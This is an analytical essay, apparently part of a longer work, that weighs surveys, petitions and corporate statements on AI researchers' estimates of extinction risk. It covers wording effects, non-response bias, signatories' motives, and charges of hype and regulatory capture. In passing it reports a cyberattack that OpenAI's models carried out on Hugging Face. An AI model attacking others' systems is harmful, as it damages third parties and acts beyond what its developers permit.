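Disempowerment would leave people alive but without control over their future. They might live under a dictatorship that AI had made impossible to overthrow, or in a world where machines made every important decision and nobody could take back control. Grace included such cases because she wanted to know about any event that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. That category is sensible for deciding how seriously to take AI, but it is broader than the 2023 statement's category of extinction, so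 the survey does not measure how many researchers agree with the signatories about extinction.

Nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. If a respondent gave a 4% chance to disempowerment and a 1% chance to everyone dying, a headline about a 5% risk of extinction would report five times the respondent's actual estimate. AI Impacts thinks the share for literal extinction may well be low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about things other than extinction. She adds that the two terms may bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" may suggest an engineered virus, while "disempowerment" may suggest governments and companies gradually handing over control.

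### How much the wording changes the answers

The answers about loss of control are inconsistent with the answers about AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances might cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high, and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Given the sizes of the groups and the spread of their answers, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The same pattern had appeared in 2022.

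No respondent contradicted themselves, because none saw both versions. The likely explanation is what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific story more probable than a general description that includes it. "Humans cannot control the machines" is easier to picture than "AI advances", so it can seem more likely.

Another pair of answers is just as hard to reconcile. An extremely bad outcome ought to include extinction and anything comparable to it, and respondents to the overall-impact question were also told to assume that very powerful AI would exist. Both features should have raised the estimates, but the mean was 9%, little more than half the figure for the direct question. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggested that answers like these could be consistent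 if some respondents thought severe disempowerment would be good. A few may think so, but it seems more likely that people gave disaster a lower probability when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes because they could see the other four.

Within ESPAI, a change of wording can roughly double an average. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that much larger effects are possible. They asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction. One group first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

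If the same thing happened to ESPAI's median, 5% would become roughly 1 in 20 million, and the expected number of deaths would fall from 400 million to 400. No other criticism of the survey casts as much doubt on its results. Similar answers to the four ESPAI questions don't rule this out, because all four asked for percentages, and an error caused by thinking in percentages would affect them all.

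AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this happened. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers far above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. As far as Grace knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it is common, the lower answers are not necessarily more accurate, because an example about lightning may lower people's estimates just as artificially as a percentage scale raises them.

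Her other argument is weaker. If people lowered their estimates after considering other rare events, she reasons, then researchers who had thought hard about advanced AI should give lower numbers than the rest. On the direct questions they gave higher ones, with a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. But people who fear a danger are more likely to spend time thinking about it, as Grace and colleagues themselves point out, so the comparison cannot show what thinking does to an estimate. (The preprint also contains a table with a much starker contrast, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. That cannot be right if the same group's median for that outcome was 5%, as another table in the preprint has it.)

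AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, so their estimates seem unlikely to shift by a factor of a million. A shift by a factor of ten would be much less surprising, and ESPAI doesn't rule it out. The simplest test would be to give the lightning examples to a random half of respondents in the next round.

### Objections to asking at all

Some researchers think the survey questions are flawed, however carefully worded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected particularly to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.

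Assuming that such machines will exist can raise a respondent's answer. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that they will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, puts the risk from them at 5% but would correctly answer 10%. However, only the overall-impact question included this assumption, and the medians for the three direct questions were as high or higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI would be capable of. He said such vague ideas serve as a smokescreen that draws attention away from more urgent problems. The vagueness does make the answers hard to interpret, but it is less clear that it inflates them. The one version of the question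 that partly specified a mechanism, the loss of human control, produced the highest estimates, so more detail might well have led to more alarming headlines.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers believe the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The survey shows that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, contrary to the frequent claim that none do. If none did, everyone else would have a good reason to relax. In response to the charge that the questionnaire primes people to think about doom, AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example.

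Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to effective altruism, funded the 2023 survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and time to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of what it raised went to the respondents. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the team bent the results, but the funder may have chosen a team that already found extinction the most interesting thing to ask about. Comparing the results with those of people who started from different questions would address that concern.

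Dietterich's most fundamental objection was that few respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, and that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason for urgent, dedicated study than for acting on the exact figures.

### When researchers name their own worries

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and published their findings in 2025. Among other questions, they asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let respondents write whatever they liked. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the 3,718 answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of them mentioned existential risk.

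Deliberate malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was not in the top ten and ranked below hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%). The alignment and control of AI, which means making sure that AI systems do what people want (4.0%), and disempowerment (1.0%) are related concerns that were counted separately. Because one answer could fall under several headings, these two and existential risk together make up at most 8.4% of answers.

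Karanam's article answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not", which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. The researchers said what worried them *most*, so those who didn't name extinction may still worry about it. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry more about misinformation. A survey like ESPAI would find a median of 5%, while in one like UCL's none of them would mention extinction, and both results would be accurate.

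Grace's team asked ESPAI respondents how much concern various developments over the next 30 years deserved. 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. Researchers can evidently believe this and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty.

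A prompted question gets a number from every respondent, including those who had barely considered the subject before the survey. Answers to an open question reflect what respondents were already thinking about, which depends on the news and their own work as well as on how serious they think a danger is. The UCL team also got answers from only about 4% of the people it contacted, so its sample is not obviously the more representative one.

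The two findings are compatible, but together they are somewhat surprising. A 5% chance that everyone dies is worse, in expected harm, than a near-certainty of more fake news. If most researchers fully believed the 5% figure, one might expect more than 3.4% of them to name that risk first. Perhaps they were thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction, or of something a century away. Perhaps they answered 5% to mean only that they couldn't rule it out. Or they may, like other people, think more about everyday concerns than about unlikely but much graver ones. The UCL results don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to treat the ESPAI median as a conviction that guides what researchers do.

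### What researchers think should be done

The 2023 extinction statement was about priorities, so ESPAI's question on how much society should prioritise AI safety research is closer to it than any probability estimate. In 2023, 70% of respondents said "more" or "much more" than at present, and only 8% said less. They saw a broad definition of this research, which covered long-term existential risks but also efforts to make algorithms easier to understand and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI.

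Support was lower when respondents had to compare one kind of work with another. After reading a summary by Stuart Russell of why a very capable system might pursue goals that nobody intended, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. The concreteness objection involves a similar distinction between whether a problem is important and whether it should come first.

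Most of the surveyed researchers also did not favor the slowdown that the pause letter had demanded seven months earlier. About 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress.

Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two results alone do not establish a trend, because the 2023 question did not include "stop" as an option and covered AI progress in general, much of which few people fear. Researchers might also favour slowing down because of jobs or misinformation, so majority support for it does not mean that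 the median estimate of extinction risk has risen.

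## Self-selection among signatories and survey respondents

Surveys and petitions include only people who chose to respond or sign. If worried researchers are more willing to do either, the results will overstate concern in the field. This distortion, called self-selection, is harder to correct in petitions because nobody counts the people who could have signed and didn't.

### Signatures without a denominator

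Estimating what share of the field signed a statement requires knowing how large the field is and how many of its members had the chance to sign. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names for their 2023 survey. Even if the 350 or so people who first signed the 2023 extinction statement were all among those authors, they would be only 1.6% of the total. Many of the others probably never received a request, so the absence of their signatures doesn't show that they disagreed. The list could have come from a field in which 2% of researchers worry about extinction or from one in which 90% do. In a field this large, someone could probably also find 350 people to sign the opposite statement.

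A few signatories are still enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher is worried, provided they meant the sentence they signed. At least one signatory, Bruce Schneier, clarified that he did not.

### Why people signed the pause letter

The most detailed evidence about signatories' reasons concerns the pause letter. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

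Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, concluded that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

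Only a few shared the letter's focus on threats to humanity's existence. "Doomsday is not upon us", said Vardi, who was more concerned about phishing, polarization and lost jobs. The roboticist Alan Winfield objected to companies releasing products that they did not understand, which he called "just bad engineering". Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was most worried about military uses. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, did fear extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it was enough reason not to build such systems. They all believed that AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention.

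The number of signatures on the pause letter therefore overstates how many experts feared extinction, though these interviews cannot show by how much. Only about a quarter of the emails led to a contribution, and signatories with mixed feelings may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec also wrote to nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, hoping to get more replies, and they acknowledge "sampling bias".

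The findings apply only partly to the extinction statement, because it is one line long and has no other lines for signatories to disagree with. But people can sign a short text for the same tactical reason, to draw attention to a cause close enough to their own.

### How far non-response could distort ESPAI

ESPAI has a denominator, because the team knows that 15% of the 18,459 people it contacted in 2023 replied. The danger here is non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. For the share of researchers who are concerned, the error is:

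bias = share who did not reply × (share concerned among respondents − share concerned among non-respondents)

A 15% response rate biases the result only if respondents and non-respondents hold different opinions. The error is then 85% of the difference between the two groups, because 85% of the people invited did not respond. A gap of 10 percentage points would put the survey's estimate off by 8.5 points.

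Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, though the exact share depends on the question. Of the researchers contacted, 15% responded, so those who gave this estimate make up about 6% of everyone contacted. Based on the replies alone, the share of all contacted researchers who hold this view could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondents hold it, to about 91%, if they all do.

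Neither extreme is believable. A true share of 6% would mean that every concerned researcher replied. Even a true share of 10% would require 60% of concerned researchers to have replied, compared with 10% of the others. Narrowing the range further requires a judgment about how strongly concern affects the decision to reply.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried this in the comments under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He supposed that concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. The odds of being concerned among respondents are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by three gives true odds of 0.22, a share of about 18% (Christiano rounded it to 20%). The same method works for other assumptions:

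| Who was more likely to reply | True share concerned, if 40% of respondents are |
|---|---|
| Concerned researchers, by a factor of 3 | 18% |
| Concerned researchers, by a factor of 2 | 25% |
| Concerned researchers, by a factor of 1.5 | 31% |
| Neither group | 40% |
| Unconcerned researchers, by a factor of 1.5 | 50% |

Christiano thought a factor of three was implausibly large and that even a factor of two would surprise him. The biggest differences the team had found between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were factors of around 1.5, and he saw no obvious reason why opinions about risk should matter more than someone's job. He therefore expected the true share to be between 30% and 50%.

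The widely cited 5% median is more sensitive to self-selection. On the question about the overall impact of advanced AI, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as other researchers, the true median among all researchers would be below 5%. If they were three times as likely, 31% of all researchers would give 5% or more. That would still be a large minority, but it would be wrong to report that the typical researcher gives at least 5%.

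Christiano was replying to a commenter called lilly, who thought the response rate was too low to support conclusions about researchers in general, and who pointed out that leading medical journals ask for surveys with response rates above 60%. Few surveys of this kind come close to that. An analysis of 199 surveys that Grace and colleagues cite found a median of 26%, and its results suggest a rate of around 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. ESPAI did comparatively well, but a low response rate is just as risky when it is normal. When Grace asked why lilly had the impression that many researchers were unconcerned, lilly cited conversations with two friends who were computer science professors, which is also a selected sample and a much smaller one.

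### What the checks for bias can exclude

The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most recipients can't have replied to warn about extinction or refused because they found the idea silly. Some could have guessed that risk was involved, since the invitation named members of the team and linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts says that people who work on existential risk often know about the survey and like it, and that a handful wrote to make sure colleagues interested in safety had been invited. In 2022 Grace had sent out invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI, and some with no logo. Every version got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She was changing other things at the same time and doesn't present this as a careful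 experiment, but if the institute's name had strongly attracted respondents, the response rates would probably have differed.

About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts calculated the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the direct question about extinction, and the medians were still 5%.

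This check does not cover the roughly 490 people, about 15% of those who looked at the survey's first pages, who left without answering anything. If all of them would have given less than a 10% chance, including them would lower the concerned share from 40% to 34%. Some people do refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, for example, read the questions and declined because he disliked their perspective. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not responded. Only 12 did so, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected from such research. One seemed to fear that it would help campaigns to slow AI down, and the other that it would draw attention away from "systemic problems".

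Margaret Mitchell ignored the invitation because, she told Scientific American, she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less email, and she was right that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate. The figure was 61% for people in industry, 66% for women and 84% for people in Asia. These differences matter less than they might, because answers varied little with citations or between industry and academia. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate probably pulled the results down slightly.

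This kind of comparison can only detect differences in publicly recorded traits. Two men of the same age at the same university, with the same number of citations, may hold opposite opinions about AI, and only the worried one may have replied.

Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how much committed campaigners can have distorted the results. Even if all of them were concerned, excluding them would lower the concerned share only from 40% to 33%. But the category is narrow. Adding those who had thought about the subject "a lot", meaning enough to have their own views, brings the total to 1,113 people, or 40% of respondents. If people with views on the subject were more eager to reply, the 10% figure would not capture this.

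The most persuasive check looks at respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. They are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey in order to warn about superhuman machines, yet their median on the direct questions was also 5%. The overall median therefore does not depend on enthusiasts, however many of them replied.

The last check cannot account for missing sceptics who have thought hard about the risk, dismissed it, and have no patience for surveys about it. It also supports the 5% figure with answers from the people who know least about the question. Christiano considered respondents' lack of thought about the risk a much larger complication than the response rate. A reader can be fairly confident that ordinary AI researchers give answers of around 5% when asked, and still doubt that those answers are worth much as evidence.

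Together, the checks make a threefold effect implausible but are consistent with a factor of 1.5 in either direction. AI Impacts accepts that some bias probably remains, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change as more of them reply. But higher payments may not raise the response rate much. Grace wrote in January 2024 that she had tried offering $100 the previous year and that, if anything, the response rate fell.

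### A survey with a lower response rate

Critics of ESPAI sometimes prefer a University College London survey in which only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but that survey is even more exposed to self-selection than ESPAI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but the analysed responses came from about 4% of those invited.

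About 70% of the people who started this survey finished it, compared with 95% for ESPAI, so a larger share could also have dropped out because of what they thought of the questions. Under the same extreme assumptions as before, the true share of researchers who worry most about existential risk could be anything from 0.1% to 96%. That range is too extreme to take seriously, but anyone who rejects ESPAI purely because 85% of researchers did not reply has a stronger reason to reject this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in questions like theirs are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

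The two surveys may be biased in different directions. A questionnaire about responsibility and public attitudes might appeal to researchers who care about fairness, privacy or the power of large companies, while one about the future of AI progress might appeal to those who expect dramatic change. Neither team can measure this bias from its own replies.

### What an openly self-selected group looks like

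In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

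One question was almost identical to ESPAI's direct question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times ESPAI's median of 5%. The mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. After the event, the median rose to between 60% and 80%.

The audience also rated the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement, and 93% agreed with it before the talk. In a July 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same sentence, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had in a 2024 survey. A petition at the talk would have collected many signatures, but they would have been a poor guide to opinion at the university.

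The book's title probably explains much of the gap, because few people spend an evening on a subject that doesn't already interest them. It can't explain the whole gap, because most of the audience worked outside academia or had retired, the organisers asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had become far more capable since 2023. Kestin and Soares mention all of these differences.

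If ESPAI had attracted mainly people who were already alarmed, its results would probably look more like these, but more than two-thirds of its respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that the sample was mostly alarmed people, but not against the more realistic possibility that concerned researchers were somewhat more likely to reply, because an effect of that size would leave the two surveys looking just as different.

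### Who becomes an AI researcher in the first place

Even a survey that everyone in the field answered would reach only people who had chosen the profession. People who fear an AI catastrophe have a reason to go into safety research, so safety researchers' high estimates of the risk partly reflect who takes such jobs. People who expect disaster also have a reason not to help build AI, which leaves fewer pessimists in the rest of the field.

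An invented example shows how strong this sorting can be. Of 1,000 computer science students, half are worried about extinction. Among the 500 worried students, 50 go into safety research and 50 into building AI. Among the other 500, five go into safety research and 150 into building AI. The safety researchers are now 91% worried (50 out of 55) and the builders 25% (50 out of 200), although nobody has changed their mind. It would be a mistake to conclude from this gap that safety research teaches people the danger is real, or that building AI teaches them it isn't.

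Kestin and Soares list career selection as one reason AI researchers' estimates might be too low. Figures from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues are consistent with this. In that survey, 9% of AI researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. Researchers may be more hopeful because they know more about AI, but few people would be likely to devote their careers to a technology they thought would do no good.

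Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, wrote, "Being an AI researcher selects for thinking AI is promising!" This selection does not necessarily lower estimates of the risk. People who think AI will soon be very powerful have more reason to enter the field, and to think AI could be dangerous, than people who think it is a fad. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who considered human-level AI inevitable were more likely than others to say that it should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%).

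For ESPAI, losing pessimists to other careers probably affects the estimates more than gaining extra safety researchers, who can be only a small part of the sample. Career choice may therefore have lowered the estimates while non-response raised them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. For statements and petitions that circulate among people who work on AI safety, career choice and the decision to sign both skew the signatories towards concern.

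Researchers who changed their minds long after choosing their careers are less affected by this problem. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not enter AI because they feared it, so selection at the start of their careers cannot explain their warnings. Selection by publicity still might, because journalists are probably more likely to report on a famous scientist who begins to fear human extinction than on one who quietly stops worrying.

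## The charge of hype and commercial interest

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement while their companies were building the technology it warns about. Critics suspect self-interest, but they make different charges. Some say that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. Others say it invites rules that only large firms can afford, a form of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the law to their advantage. Still others say it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Many critics make two of these charges, but each predicts different behaviour.

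### Extinction as advertising

Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in AI, argued in a 2023 essay for Undark that warnings of extinction might help companies sell AI. Anyone who believes that AI could end human existence must also believe that it is extremely powerful, he reasoned, and a business that believes this will worry about being left behind. "Doomsaying is great marketing", he wrote. On the day of the statement's release, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!"

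Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely concerned, and Rushkoff told PopSci that "most of them" meant well. Their version of the charge is hard to refute, because a sincere warning can still be good publicity. But if advertising is the main reason for the warnings, they should come mostly from people with something to sell, and those people should warn more as they have more to sell.

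Most of the signatories, including the more than 100 professors of AI, worked at universities and had no chatbot to sell. Professors benefit when their subject seems important, and Calo predicted that the statement would lead to donations for computer science labs. Still, a professor could attract just as much money by promising that AI will cure cancer.

Several founders also gave their warnings before they had a product. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The next year, when the company was still tiny and little known, he told the web forum LessWrong in a written interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, a year before he helped found OpenAI and nine years before he started xAI. In February 2015, ten months before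 OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The journalist Garrison Lovely collected this remark and many others by executives for The Obsolete Newsletter in 2024.

That June, Altman predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. He evidently saw no conflict between the danger and the business. In a May email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, he had written that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. The email was private, so it was not advertising to customers, but it may still have been a sales pitch, since Altman wanted support from Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI.

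As OpenAI grew, Altman sounded less worried. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction. In October 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay on AI's possible benefits, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. The change counts against the idea that fear of extinction sells chatbots, because both men would then have had reason to talk about it more once they had chatbots to sell.

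A commenter on Lovely's article offered another explanation. Altman might have used the fear to win funding and support for OpenAI, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely agreed that some people may have exploited the fear, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. The commenter's account fits the dates and explains the early warnings as a way to attract donors and idealistic researchers, but it does not explain why a company with hundreds of millions of customers would keep issuing them.

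Both men were warning about AI again by September 2026. Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman wrote that "pacing" would be "well worth this cost", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Amodei gave as one of his reasons a cyberattack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face two months earlier. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it's impossible to tell from the timing alone whether the attack or the planned share sale mattered more.

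### What Anthropic told its investors

A company's share prospectus is useful for testing the charge that AI risk warnings are advertising, because it is meant to sell shares and the law punishes false statements in it. Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of its rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, while Meta's ran to 15,600 when that company went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

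Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that a catastrophe might be too expensive for the entire insurance industry to cover, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The website The State of AI points out that Anthropic had for years been able to talk about existential risk with little consequence, and that the subject was part of its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it puts in a prospectus. That is a limited reason to take the passage seriously. Shareholders can sue over an omitted risk but have little to complain about if a company lists an unnecessary one, so lawyers tend to list everything. The wording is also cautious. In the full sentence, which Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic states that "concerns have been raised"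 inside and outside the company that AI without adequate safeguards could pose such risks, but gives no opinion on how likely they are.

Anthropic's account of how its warnings might hurt the company is more informative. It told investors that the regulation it argues for could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible results of its public positions.

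Some of this trouble had already begun. Donald Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But that dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so it shows that restricting customers can be expensive for the company, but not that talking about extinction can be.

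The warnings also bring in business. Ortutay describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Lansing makes a similar point about public relations. But Anthropic's reputation for being careful probably attracts these customers more than the danger does. A bank that wants an AI system to handle its accounts has an obvious reason to prefer a cautious supplier and no reason to want a product that could cause a catastrophe.

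When Amodei addressed investors directly, he emphasised the benefits. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him as saying in the company's promotional video that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if "we do this right". He added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully.

In its IPO, Anthropic sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, so the price cannot show that the warnings helped. It also cannot show that investors thought extinction unlikely. If AI kills everyone, government bonds will be worth no more than Anthropic shares, so even a frightened investor gains nothing by demanding a lower price because of that risk.

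Investors care about a slowdown because, unlike with extinction, they would survive to bear the losses. After Amodei and Altman called for one in September, ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the prospect of weaker demand for chips and data centres. Warning that AI is powerful may help to sell it, but Amodei and Altman were asking for restrictions, which would reduce sales if governments imposed them.

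### Rules that only large firms can afford

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who declined to sign the 2023 extinction statement, is the best-known proponent of the capture charge. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open source. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of much the same thing.

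The economics behind the charge are sound. If a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Open-source developers also cannot recall or monitor a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a rule that makes developers responsible for every later use could stop them from releasing models at all.

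Other industries have done this. In 2009 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Rival tobacco companies opposed it, calling it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because its limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the market leader.

Altman's testimony to the US Senate on 16 May 2023 fits the charge well. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI models, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. That month he also warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules became too burdensome, which Calo found telling. He soon withdrew the threat, but *TIME* reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

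California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024, was the first serious American test of whether large AI firms wanted burdensome rules. It would have required developers to write safety plans for their largest models and to be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. Large firms that wanted such rules should have welcomed the bill, or at least tolerated it.

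Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's SB 1047, as Lovely describes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Ng and LeCun, who accused OpenAI of seeking regulation, sided with OpenAI in opposing the bill. Musk supported it although it would have applied to his company xAI.

Anthropic's position changed during the debate. Lansing counts the company as an opponent because it objected to the original text in July. After amendments met some of its objections, Amodei wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, a weaker California law that took effect in 2026 and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

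OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not fully clear it of the charge. The company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, and a firm that hopes to help write federal rules has good reason to oppose a state law written by others. A better test is what an AI company proposes when it can write the rules itself.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. It would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would be required to consider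 the harm to the developer but not the harm of leaving the model available. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

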